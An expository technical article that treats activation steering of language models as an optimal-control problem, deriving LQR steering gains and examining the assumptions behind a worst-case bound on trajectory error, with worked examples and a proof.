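# Tracking-error bounds from optimal control for activation steering, and what they assume

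## Steering a language model as a tracking problem

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an engineer adds chosen vectors to its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics for keeping a changing system near a target, as cruise control keeps a car near its set speed. Since 2023, several research groups have applied it to steering. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, April 2026) derives worst-case bounds on how far the steered activations can stray from their target. Such bounds are attractive for AI safety because most of the evidence about steering consists of test scores. A bound also covers untested inputs, though how many depends on its assumptions.

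### Activations and feature directions

A transformer language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, the token's activation. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. In each layer, an attention part mixes in information from the activations of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the "residual stream". After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to choose the next token, appends that token to the text and runs the stack again.

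Write $z_k$ for the final token's activation as it enters layer $k$, and $\varphi_k$ for everything the layer does to it:

$$z_{k+1} = \varphi_k(z_k).$$

This line simplifies how a real layer works. A real layer takes in the activations of all the tokens in the prompt, but Skifstad and colleagues keep only the final token's, so that the vector to be controlled always has the same size. The earlier tokens still influence the result through attention, so their effect is included in the function $\varphi_k$. As a result, $\varphi_k$ differs somewhat between prompts, even for the same layer of the same model, which matters when someone wants to use a single matrix for all prompts.

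Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, gave an early and simple recipe for steering. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation at one layer, multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient and added the result during later runs. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 numbers, a similar vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

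Most later work averages over many prompts. The procedure goes by the name of difference in means, and *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) mentions other ways of combining the activations but finds no sign in the literature that they do better. One set of prompts shows the concept (or the wanted behaviour), a second set lacks it, and the engineer records the activations of both at layer $k$. If $m_k^+$ and $m_k^-$ are the two averages, then

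$$e_k = m_k^+ - m_k^-, \qquad \mu_k = \lVert e_k \rVert, \qquad v_k = e_k/\mu_k .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the length of the difference, and the unit vector $v_k$ is the feature direction. The feature strength of an activation $z_k$ is its dot product with this direction, $v_k^\top z_k$.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the averages are $(3,1)$ and $(0,-3)$. Their difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the feature direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. An activation $(2,1)$ then has feature strength $0.6\cdot 2 + 0.8\cdot 1 = 2$. If the engineer wants a strength of 4, the smallest vector to add is twice the feature direction, $(1.2,\,1.6)$. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the smallest correction is always unique and lies along the feature direction $v_k$.

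The 4 in this example is a setpoint, written $\beta^*_k$. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so Skifstad and colleagues set a separate value for each layer, $\beta^*_k = \lambda\mu_k$, where the user picks a single $\lambda$ for the whole model (0.8 in the example).

Feature strength measures only the intended concept if the directions of other concepts are perpendicular to $v_k$. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that these directions are only approximately perpendicular, but report that the approximation is good enough for steering in practice. Any guarantee about feature strength therefore applies to the dot product with $v_k$, and not necessarily to the concept itself.

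### Layers as time steps

Steering at every layer changes the equation to

$$z_{k+1} = \varphi_k(z_k) + u_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is the steering input. This is the standard form of a control problem in discrete time, with the layer number in the place of the clock.

| Control term | Car with cruise control | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | seconds | layer index $k$ |
| State | motion of the car | activation $z_k$ |
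| Input | throttle | added vector $u_k$ |
| Measured output | speedometer reading | feature strength $v_k^\top z_k$ |
| Setpoint | chosen speed | $\beta^*_k$ |
| Disturbance | hills, wind | whatever the engineer's model of a layer leaves out |

A language model is in some ways easier to control than a car. Its equations are known exactly, since anyone who can steer it also has its weights, and its activations can be read without a sensor. The input has as many dimensions as the state and is added to it directly, so an engineer could set $z_{k+1}$ to any value by choosing $u_k$ as the desired activation minus $\varphi_k(z_k)$. The problem is still hard because large interventions spoil the text, so a useful controller has to reach the setpoint with small ones.

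Each run goes from the first layer to the last and produces one token, and the next token requires a new run. Skifstad and colleagues do not plan across tokens; they apply the same controller afresh in each run. A bound derived in this setting therefore covers the production of a single token. A paragraph of output takes several hundred such runs, and each run adds a token to the next one's prompt.

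A fixed added vector, $u_k = c\,v_k$ with $c$ chosen beforehand, is open-loop control: nothing that happens in the current run can alter the input. In closed-loop control the input depends on the measured error. Skifstad and colleagues use

$$u_k = (\beta^*_k - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k ,$$

where the gain $K_k$ is a matrix that they compute in advance.

Suppose a layer passes its activation on unchanged, with the same feature direction and a setpoint of 4 at its input and output. Two prompts have feature strengths of 2 and 3.5. Adding the fixed vector $2v$ brings the first to 4 and the second to 5.5, an overshoot three times as large as the original error. The closed-loop rule with $K$ equal to the identity matrix brings both to 4. Half that gain brings them to 3 and 3.75, which leaves half of each error but requires a smaller intervention. Real layers don't give such exact results, because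 $\varphi_k$ changes the activation as the correction passes through the layer.

The literature uses "feedback" and "closed loop" inconsistently. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in their survey *When control meets large language models*, describe activation steering as "state-feedback control", although their formula adds a fixed vector. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the difference in means as an error signal (target average minus current average), which makes ordinary steering a simple feedback controller. Skifstad and colleagues object that such signals come from a training set before the model runs, so the result is in effect open loop. They seem to be right, because an average error over past prompts contains no information about the current prompt, and the theorems about feedback concern errors measured as the system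 runs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, makes the same distinction, classing constant interventions as open loop and requiring a closed-loop input to change with the current error.

### From prompts to layers, 2023 to 2026

The first control-theoretic papers on language models treated the prompt as the control input and each token as a time step. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, May 2023) described language models as discrete-time stochastic dynamical systems and concluded that a user can prompt a well-trained model into any meaningful state, under its definition of meaning. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, October 2023) reported experiments on which next tokens a short prompt can force.

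In 2024 researchers began applying the control input inside the model. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, already treated a forward pass as a trajectory through the layers. Their method leaves an activation alone if it lies in an allowed region and otherwise moves it there by the smallest possible step. They reserve the word "control" for methods with a formal guarantee and call the rest "steering". Their own guarantee covers activations, and extending it to the text requires further assumptions, which they call rigid. A month later Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, trained a value function (an estimate of how good the output will be) on the model's hidden states and used its gradient to choose the signal added to those states.

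Steering was first called feedback steering in October 2025, when Nguyen and colleagues applied the PID controller, the standard controller in industry. They present the layer-by-layer view as a departure from earlier control work. This is true of most of that work, but hardly of LiSeCo.

Skifstad and colleagues posted *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* in April 2026. Their method, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical rule that balances tracking error against the size of the input. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper as a 2026 poster, and the abstract there still includes the phrase "formal guarantees on steering performance". By July, *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) had extended LQR steering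 to models that generate actions instead of text.

### Linear approximations and the size of an error

LQR works on linear equations, and a transformer layer is not linear. The usual remedy is to approximate it near a reference point by its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output number $i$ changes with input number $j$. Take an invented layer with two numbers,

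$$\varphi(a,b) = (a + 0.1\,b^2,\;\; b + 0.2\,ab).$$

At the point $(1,1)$ its output is $(1.1,\,1.2)$ and its Jacobian is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input shifts by $(0.1,\,0.2)$, the Jacobian predicts an output shift of $(0.14,\,0.26)$, while the true shift is $(0.144,\,0.264)$. The remainder, the part that the linear prediction misses, is $(0.004,\,0.004)$. Doubling the input shift makes the remainder four times as large, $(0.016,\,0.016)$. Smooth functions typically behave this way, so the linear model can be excellent close to the reference point and poor further out.

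A whole model needs one reference activation per layer. Skifstad and colleagues take the averages of the wanted prompts, $m_k^+$, as this nominal trajectory. If $\delta z_k$ is the deviation of the actual activation from it, the steered model approximately obeys

$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k .$$

Control engineers call this a linear time-varying (LTV) system because it is linear in the deviation and the input, and its matrix changes from step to step. Suppose the invented layer is the first of two, and the second has a Jacobian with rows $(0.9,\,0)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$. Without steering, a deviation of $(0.1,\,0.2)$ becomes $(0.14,\,0.26)$ after the first layer and $(0.126,\,0.274)$ after the second. Adding an input of $(-0.04,\,-0.06)$ after the first layer returns the deviation to $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which the second layer maps to $(0.09,\,0.21)$. For GPT-2-XL, each Jacobian would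 have 2.56 million entries.

An error bound limits the norm of the error, a single number that measures its size. The Euclidean norm of $(3,4)$ is its length, 5, while the maximum norm is its largest absolute entry, 4. A bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The matrix $A$ above turns $(3,4)$ into $(3.8,\,5.4)$, stretching it by a factor of 1.32, and shrinks $(4,-3)$ to 0.88 of its length. The largest stretch factor in any direction is about 1.324, which is the operator norm of $A$. If the norm were below 1, the layer would shrink every deviation.

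### Worst-case bounds, averages and probabilities

These pieces give a worst-case bound on the output deviation. For a shift $(s,t)$ away from $(1,1)$, the remainder of the invented layer is exactly $(0.1\,t^2,\;0.2\,st)$, and its length is at most 0.116 times the squared length of the shift. If the shift has length at most 0.5, the linear part of the output deviation is at most $1.324 \times 0.5 \approx 0.662$ and the remainder adds at most $0.116 \times 0.25 = 0.029$, so the output deviates by less than 0.70.

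This conditional statement holds whenever its premise is true, even if an adversary chooses the shift. It gives no information about a shift of length 0.6. Using it requires showing that the shift stays below 0.5, and for a real model, establishing that sort of premise takes most of the work.

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR by having the model Gemma-2-2B continue prompts from a standard collection, in five rounds of 1,000. A classifier marked 4.16% of the continuations as toxic without steering and 0.18% with A-LQR. That is a large average improvement on those prompts, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to another prompt, especially one written to defeat the steering.

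A bound that holds with a stated probability falls between these two. Bhargava and colleagues call a model controllable to degree $\varepsilon$ on a dataset if, for a randomly drawn pair of starting text and desired output, the probability that no prompt of a given length can force that output is at most $\varepsilon$. In their experiments on Wikipedia text, prompts of up to ten tokens could force the correct next token at least 97% of the time. A bound of this kind allows exceptions and does not carry over to text from another source.

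The tracking theorem for A-LQR gives a worst-case bound. It assumes a constant for each layer that limits the remainder, as 0.116 did above. We derived that constant algebraically for the invented layer. For Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues estimated it as the largest value among sampled runs, and they point to statistical methods that would give a safe overestimate with a stated probability. With the sampled constant, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold in every case. With a statistical overestimate, it would hold with the stated probability.

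## How LQR computes the steering input

A linear quadratic regulator assigns a cost to every possible sequence of steering inputs and uses the cheapest one. Layer $k$ contributes

$$c_k = u_k^\top R_k\,u_k + \delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k ,$$

and if $T$ is the index of the last activation, the total cost is

$$J = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{T-1} + \delta z_T^\top Q_T\,\delta z_T ,$$

where the deviations follow the linear model $\delta z_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$.

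The matrix $Q_k$ determines how heavily a deviation at layer $k$ is penalized, and $R_k$ does the same for an input there. The terminal weight $Q_T$ penalizes the deviation that remains just before the model chooses its next token. In the simplest case, all three are multiples of the identity matrix. With $Q_k = qI$, for instance, the penalty is $q$ times the deviation's squared length, so one deviation of length 2 is penalized as much as four of length 1. $Q_k$ may be zero in directions that don't matter, but $R_k$ must penalize inputs in every direction.

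Stanford's lecture slides *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009) describe small deviations and small inputs as "usually competing objectives", because a large input can drive the state to zero quickly. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set the trade-off between them. LQR has no other criterion for a good intervention, so anything an engineer cares about in the text has to be expressed through $Q$, $R$ and the choice of target.

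Textbook versions multiply $u_k$ by a matrix $B_k$, because inputs to most machines act only in certain directions (a throttle can't push a car sideways). Steering adds a vector directly to the activation, so $B_k$ is the identity matrix and the formulas below omit it.

### Working backward from the last layer

Finding the cheapest sequence looks like a search over all layers at once. It splits into one small problem per layer if the calculation starts at the end. Suppose the lowest cost that anyone can achieve from layer $k+1$ onward is $\delta z_{k+1}^\top S_{k+1}\,\delta z_{k+1}$ for some known matrix $S_{k+1}$. At the end this is true with $S_T = Q_T$, because no further choices remain. The best input at layer $k$ then minimises

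$$u^\top R_k u + (A_k\delta z_k + u)^\top S_{k+1}(A_k\delta z_k + u).$$

The first part is the price of the input, and the second is the price of everything that follows from it. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $(R_k + S_{k+1})\,u = -S_{k+1}A_k\,\delta z_k$. The best input is therefore $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$, with the gain

$$K_k = (R_k + S_{k+1})^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k .$$

After this input the deviation becomes $\hat A_k\,\delta z_k$, where $\hat A_k = A_k - K_k$ is the closed-loop matrix. Putting the input back into the cost gives the matrix for the layer before:

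$$S_k = Q_k + K_k^\top R_k K_k + \hat A_k^\top S_{k+1}\hat A_k .$$

Its terms penalize the current deviation, the input that corrects it, and the deviation passed on to the next layer. Zhao, in *Optimal Control*, substitutes the gain into this expression and cancels terms to get the discrete-time Riccati equation in the more compact form found in most textbooks, $S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}A_k - A_k^\top S_{k+1}(R_k+S_{k+1})^{-1}S_{k+1}A_k$. Repeating it from the last layer to the first produces every gain without using the current prompt's activations.

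A version with a single number shows how the gains behave. Let $a = 1.1$ in every layer, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% per layer, and let $q$, $r$ and the terminal weight all equal 1. At the last layer the gain is $1.1 \times 1/(1+1) = 0.55$, and the closed-loop factor is $1.1 - 0.55 = 0.55$. The next value of $S$ is $1 + 0.55^2 + 0.55^2 = 1.605$. One layer earlier, the gain is therefore $1.1 \times 1.605/2.605 \approx 0.678$, and the closed-loop factor is about 0.422. Further steps back change little:

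| Layers still to go | $S_{k+1}$ | Gain $K_k$ | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 1.605 | 0.678 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 1.746 | 0.699 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 1.769 | 0.703 | 0.397 |

Earlier gains are larger because a deviation that persists from an early layer is penalized again at every later one. If the layers halved deviations by themselves ($a = 0.5$), the last gain would be only 0.25 and the one before it about 0.265, because LQR makes small corrections to errors that the model would soon remove anyway.

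Suppose the deviation is 1 with two layers to go. LQR adds $-0.678$ and then $-0.232$, which shrinks the deviation to 0.422 and then 0.232. The total cost is 1.746, compared with 3.67 for no steering and 2.21 for cancelling the whole deviation at once with an input of $-1.1$. Full cancellation has a higher cost than LQR's partial correction because its squared inputs sum to 1.21, compared with 0.51 for LQR.

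### From two sets of prompts to a steering rule

A-LQR does nearly all its work before the model receives a user's prompt:

1. Collect one set of prompts with the wanted property and one without it. For toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues took prompts with toxicity scores of at most 0.1 and at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. From the average activations of the two sets, compute each layer's feature direction $v_k$ and, for a chosen $\lambda$, its setpoint $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$.
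3. Compute each layer's Jacobian $A_k$ at the average activation $m_k^+$ of the wanted prompts, with no steering input. This is the step that needs the most memory.
4. Choose $Q_k$, $R_k$ and $Q_T$, run the Riccati recursion once, and store the gains.

While the model writes, the controller only applies the feedback rule from the previous section. With $\alpha_k = \beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k$ for the shortfall in feature strength, the rule is

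$$u_k = \alpha_k K_k v_k .$$

The formula comes from putting the activation's deviation from its target into $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$. A-LQR's target is the closest activation to the current one that has the right feature strength, $z_k' = z_k + \alpha_k v_k$. Skifstad and colleagues prove that this point is unique by splitting any correction $x$ into a multiple of $v_k$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't change the feature strength, so the multiple has to be $\alpha_k$ to reach the setpoint. The squared length of $x$ is then $\alpha_k^2$ plus the squared length of the perpendicular part, which is smallest only when that part is zero.

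In the earlier two-dimensional example, the shortest correction is $(1.2,\,1.6)$, which has length 2. Changing only the second coordinate also works, but requires $(0,\,2.5)$, which has length 2.5. The theorem concerns a correction to one activation at one layer. It doesn't imply that A-LQR's input points along $v_k$. The correction takes effect after the layer has run, so the rule adds $K_k v_k$, which points in a different direction from $v_k$ when the layer's Jacobian is uneven.

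Because A-LQR measures the deviation from $z_k'$, its error leaves out differences between prompts that have nothing to do with the feature, such as what the user asked about. A controller that pulled every activation toward the average $m_k^+$ would remove those differences too. However, the Riccati recursion assumes that the error obeys $\delta z_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$, which requires a reference trajectory that the layers themselves would produce. The target $z_k'$ changes with the activation, and passing it through layer $k$ does not generally produce $z_{k+1}'$. A-LQR therefore uses gains that are optimal for following a fixed trajectory to approach a moving target. Skifstad and colleagues call the resulting policies "approximately-optimal".

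The rule becomes simpler for a single feature, because $K_k v_k$ is a fixed vector that the engineer can compute in advance. A-LQR adds the same direction at a given layer for every prompt, as ordinary steering does, and only the strength depends on the measured error. Skifstad and colleagues report that the gain matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 2 GB. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors $K_k v_k$ would take up about half a megabyte. Storing the whole matrices is useful only when the feature directions change and the gains stay the same.

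### What Q, R and λ do

Multiplying $Q$, $R$ and $Q_T$ by the same constant multiplies every $S_k$ by that constant and leaves the gains unchanged, so the gains depend only on the ratios among the three. A larger $Q$ or a smaller $R$ raises the gain. In the single-number example, $r = 100$ reduces the last gain to 0.011, and the controller barely acts. With $r = 0.01$ the gain is 1.089, and only about 1% of the deviation remains after the layer.

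*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* increases $R$ to phase out steering as a robot carries out a task. The robot's model plans its actions in chunks. Steering is strong at the start, and the method raises $R$ exponentially from one chunk to the next, up to a value at which steering becomes negligible.

By contrast, $\lambda$ moves the target and does not appear in the recursion, so a user can change it between prompts without recomputing anything. A $\lambda$ below 1 can still set a target beyond the wanted average, because the setpoint $\lambda\mu_k$ is measured from zero, while the two averages can lie anywhere along the feature direction. In the two-dimensional example, the wanted average $(3,1)$ has feature strength 2.6 and the other average has $-2.4$, so $\mu = 5$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the setpoint is 4, well past the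 wanted average's 2.6.

The two kinds of setting can have similar effects on text output, since the input is the product of the shortfall and the gain. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, report that a larger $Q$, a larger $\lambda$ or a smaller $R$ each strengthens steering. When they steered a video model toward the colour red and raised only $Q$, from $I$ to $3I$, red became steadily more prominent. For language models, Skifstad and colleagues found that raising $Q$ lowered toxicity at every $\lambda$ they tried, until the text became incoherent. Raising $Q_T$ had a similar but weaker effect. They chose the weights by trial on toxicity and then kept the same values for truthfulness and for inducing concepts. The input is therefore optimal only for weights that were themselves chosen by testing the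 model's text.

### Cheapest on average, or safest in the worst case

With fixed weights and an exact linear model, LQR has the lowest summed cost of any controller, whatever the initial deviation. Real layers also add a disturbance that the linear model leaves out. If this disturbance is random with a mean of zero and independent from layer to layer, LQR still minimises the expected cost. The optimal gains don't depend on the disturbance's distribution, which lecture slides from Stanford describe as surprising. Although the method is meant to prevent rare failures, the same gains are optimal whether disturbances are small and frequent or enormous and rare.

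The zero-mean condition is also doubtful here. Passing the average activation $m_k^+$ through layer $k$ does not give exactly $m_{k+1}^+$, and much of this gap recurs in every run. The best controller for following the averages would add a constant vector at each layer to cancel the recurring part, but A-LQR sets its nominal input to zero.

Control engineers use H-infinity design instead of LQR to protect against the worst disturbance. The goal is a feedback rule that keeps the summed cost below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's total size (the sum of its squares) for any disturbance. The recursion resembles LQR's, except that it assumes the disturbance at each layer is the one that makes the cost as high as possible.

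Two layers of the single-number example are enough to separate the two goals. Start with no deviation. The first layer adds a disturbance $w_1$, the controller answers with $-Kw_1$, and the second layer adds $w_2$. The total cost is

$$w_1^2 + K^2w_1^2 + \big((1.1-K)\,w_1 + w_2\big)^2 .$$

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected cost is $2 + K^2 + (1.1-K)^2$. LQR's gain of 0.55 minimises it. For the worst case, let an adversary choose any pair with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$:

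| Design | Gain | Expected cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.550 | 2.605 | 1.930 |
| H-infinity | 0.756 | 2.690 | 1.832 |

The H-infinity controller steers more strongly than the LQR controller. Its objective is about 3% higher on average and about 5% lower in the worst case. The two columns use disturbances of different total size, so values can be compared only within a column. The difference is small in this example, but it grows when an adversary can exploit directions that contribute little to the average, as someone writing prompts to defeat a safety measure might.

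Skifstad and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for A-LQR. The bound is compatible with LQR's focus on averages because the theorem holds for any choice of gains. It limits the chosen controller's error but doesn't rule out another controller with a lower bound. H-infinity's guarantee also differs from this bound, because it limits a sum over all layers rather than the deviation at each layer.

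### Why the classical stability margins don't apply

Much of LQR's reputation comes from its stability margins. A gain margin is the range of factors by which the controller's input can be multiplied without errors growing without limit. A phase margin is the corresponding range for shifts in timing. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this robustness to an inequality that Kalman proved for linear quadratic regulators. Postlethwaite (2000), in an email titled *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, gives the standard figures for continuous time: LQR tolerates any increase in the input, a reduction of at least half, and a phase shift of at least 60 degrees in either direction.

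These figures apply to continuous time, but a transformer computes in discrete steps, so they don't show that a steered language model can tolerate a good deal of error in the Jacobians. Postlethwaite notes that discrete-time controllers approach the continuous-time figures as the sampling rate rises, but a transformer can't be sampled between its layers. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derived margins for discrete time and found that they depend on the system's own matrices.

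The single-number example shows how much narrower they can be. After many backward steps, its gain settles at about 0.703. With this gain multiplied by $c$, errors die out only if $1.1 - 0.703\,c$ lies between $-1$ and 1, which requires $c$ between about 0.14 and 2.99. As $r$ shrinks, the controller tracks more tightly, but its gain approaches 1.1 and the upper limit on $c$ falls to 1.91.

Even the discrete-time margins apply to a gain that has converged to a fixed value. According to LQR notes from the University of Washington, the backward recursion for a system with constant matrices converges to fixed gains if the system is stabilisable (some feedback rule can make its errors die out). A transformer has different matrices at every layer, so its gains have no fixed value to converge to.

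The larger problem is that stability concerns what happens after infinitely many steps, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. An error that grows by 5% per layer is unstable by definition, yet after 26 layers it is only 3.6 times its original size. A stable system, on the other hand, can do badly over the same distance. The closed-loop matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

is stable, because repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector toward zero. It first turns the error $(0,1)$ into $(10,\,0.5)$, and the error stays longer than it was at the start for seven layers. For a model of fixed depth, the useful quantity is the product of the closed-loop matrices over the layers that remain.

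### Small errors are cheap

How small can a controller make the error if the size of the input doesn't matter? Subtracting the gain formula from $A_k$ gives the closed-loop matrix directly:

$$\hat A_k = (R_k + S_{k+1})^{-1}R_k\,A_k .$$

If $S_{k+1}$ is invertible, then as $R_k$ approaches zero, the gain approaches $A_k$ and $\hat A_k$ approaches zero. In the limit, the input $-A_k\,\delta z_k$ cancels the deviation that the linear model predicts at the next layer. One layer is enough because steering can add a vector in any direction. A controller with a single scalar input generally needs several steps to remove an error in several dimensions, if it can do so at all.

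The formula also gives a rate. Suppose $R_k = rI$ and $Q_k = qI$ at every layer, with a terminal weight at least as large as $qI$. Then $S_{k+1}$ is also at least $qI$, and in the Euclidean operator norm

$$\lVert \hat A_k \rVert \le \frac{r}{r+q}\,\lVert A_k\rVert .$$

With $r = q$, the controller halves the largest possible stretch of each layer, and with $q = 99\,r$, it reduces that stretch to 1% of its original value. Increasing $q$ relative to $r$ can therefore make the closed-loop matrices arbitrarily small. A small closed-loop matrix reflects the choice of weights and is not evidence that the model was easy to steer.

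As $R$ approaches zero, the input under A-LQR's own rule approaches $\alpha_k A_k v_k$. This is the change the linear model predicts in the layer's output if $\alpha_k v_k$ were added to its incoming activation $z_k$. With a very small $R$, A-LQR thus approximates moving each activation to its setpoint just before the layer runs. The layer may then produce a feature strength other than the next setpoint, so some error can remain even in a perfectly linear model.

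Take the activation $(2,1)$ with its shortfall of 2 and a linear layer that multiplies its input by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer changes the difference between the averages from $(3,4)$ to $(3.8,\,5.4)$, so $\mu$ rises from 5 to 6.60 and the setpoint from 4 to 5.28. Without steering, the feature strength after the layer is 2.57. The limiting input, $(1.52,\,2.16)$, has length 2.64 and raises the feature strength to 5.22, leaving an error of 0.07 out of an initial gap of 2.71. If this is the last layer and $r$ equals the terminal weight, the gain is half as large, so an input of length 1.32 raises the feature strength to 3.90 and closes about half of the gap.

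A method that needs no Jacobian closes it completely. Let the layer run, measure the feature strength of its output, and add the missing amount along the new feature direction:

$$u_k = \big(\beta_{k+1}^* - v_{k+1}^\top\varphi_k(z_k)\big)\,v_{k+1} .$$

With the clamp, the feature strength equals the setpoint exactly, for any prompt and however nonlinear the layer is. By the minimum-perturbation theorem, no shorter vector achieves this. In the example, the clamp adds a vector of length 2.71 in the same direction as A-LQR's limiting input. The directions agree because this layer maps the old feature direction to the new one. If a real layer does roughly the same, the Jacobian contributes little to a controller with a very small $R$.

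Anyone with access to the activations can therefore achieve zero setpoint error with one dot product and one addition per layer. LQR can instead accept some error in exchange for a smaller intervention, using the Jacobians to determine which errors later layers will amplify. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large inputs affect the text. The best evidence so far comes from Skifstad and colleagues, who gave a PID controller the same setpoints as A-LQR. The PID controller removed more toxicity at moderate values of $\lambda$, but its text became incoherent from $\lambda = 2$, where A-LQR's mostly stayed coherent. They suggest that the optimisation only begins to help when the target is extreme, because a simpler controller can reach a modest target without damaging the output.

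## The worst-case bound on trajectory error

The clamp holds one number per layer at its setpoint and does not constrain the rest of the activation. Theorem 4.2 of Skifstad and colleagues bounds the error of the whole activation vector at every layer. This trajectory error, $\delta z_k = z_k - \bar z_k$, is the difference between the steered activation and the nominal one.

### Premises and statement

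The theorem applies to the steered model $z_{k+1} = \varphi_k(z_k) + u_k$ under four conditions:

1. Each layer map $\varphi_k$ is twice continuously differentiable, so its first and second derivatives exist and never jump.
2. The nominal trajectory has no steering input. It may fail to obey the layer map by a nominal residual $\varepsilon_k$, so that $\bar z_{k+1} = \varphi_k(\bar z_k) + \varepsilon_k$.
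3. The controller feeds back the full trajectory error, $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$. The gains can be any matrices, whether or not they come from LQR.
4. In some neighbourhood of the nominal activation, the remainder $r_k(\delta z) = \varphi_k(\bar z_k + \delta z) - \varphi_k(\bar z_k) - A_k\,\delta z$ has length at most $\tfrac{L_k}{2}\lVert\delta z\rVert^2$.

Write $\hat\Phi_{k,j} = \hat A_{k-1}\cdots\hat A_j$ for the product of the closed-loop matrices from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, and let $\hat\Phi_{k,k}$ be the identity. Then

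$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\hat\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta z_1\rVert \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

Any vector norm will do, as long as the matrices use the matching operator norm. (The paper's main text prints $L_2$ where this formula has $L_i$. The appendix has the correct version.)

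The smoothness condition is mild, since the feed-forward networks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use smooth activation functions. A network built on ReLU, which has a kink at zero, would violate it. Smoothness also guarantees that a finite $L_k$ exists, because the second derivatives are bounded on any ball around $\bar z_k$, and so the remainder has a quadratic bound by Taylor's theorem. The size of $L_k$ remains an open question and depends on the size of the ball.

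The feedback condition requires the controller to correct the error in every direction. A-LQR's rule, $u_k = \alpha_k K_k v_k$, responds only to the shortfall along $v_k$, so an error perpendicular to $v_k$ gets no correction. With $\hat A_k = A_k - K_k$, the theorem therefore describes the LQR controller from which A-LQR takes its gains, not the rule that A-LQR runs.

Since $\varphi_k$ varies between prompts, the theorem also applies to only one prompt at a time. Its matrices and constants must describe how the layers act on that prompt.

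### The proof

Start by subtracting the nominal trajectory from the steered one:

$$\delta z_{k+1} = \varphi_k(\bar z_k + \delta z_k) + u_k - \varphi_k(\bar z_k) - \varepsilon_k .$$

By the definition of the remainder, the difference between the two values of $\varphi_k$ equals $A_k\,\delta z_k + r_k(\delta z_k)$. Inserting the feedback $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$ then gives

$$\delta z_{k+1} = \hat A_k\,\delta z_k + d_k ,$$

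where the disturbance $d_k = r_k(\delta z_k) - \varepsilon_k$ combines the remainder with the nominal residual. The equation is exact because it includes the remainder.

Next, unroll the recursion. The first steps are

$$\delta z_2 = \hat A_1\delta z_1 + d_1, \qquad \delta z_3 = \hat A_2\hat A_1\delta z_1 + \hat A_2 d_1 + d_2 .$$

Each further layer multiplies everything so far by its closed-loop matrix and adds a new disturbance. By induction,

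$$\delta z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\,d_i \;+\; \hat\Phi_{k,1}\,\delta z_1 .$$

The last step is to take norms. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and a matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor of its operator norm. Replacing $\lVert d_i\rVert$ by $\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2$ completes the proof.

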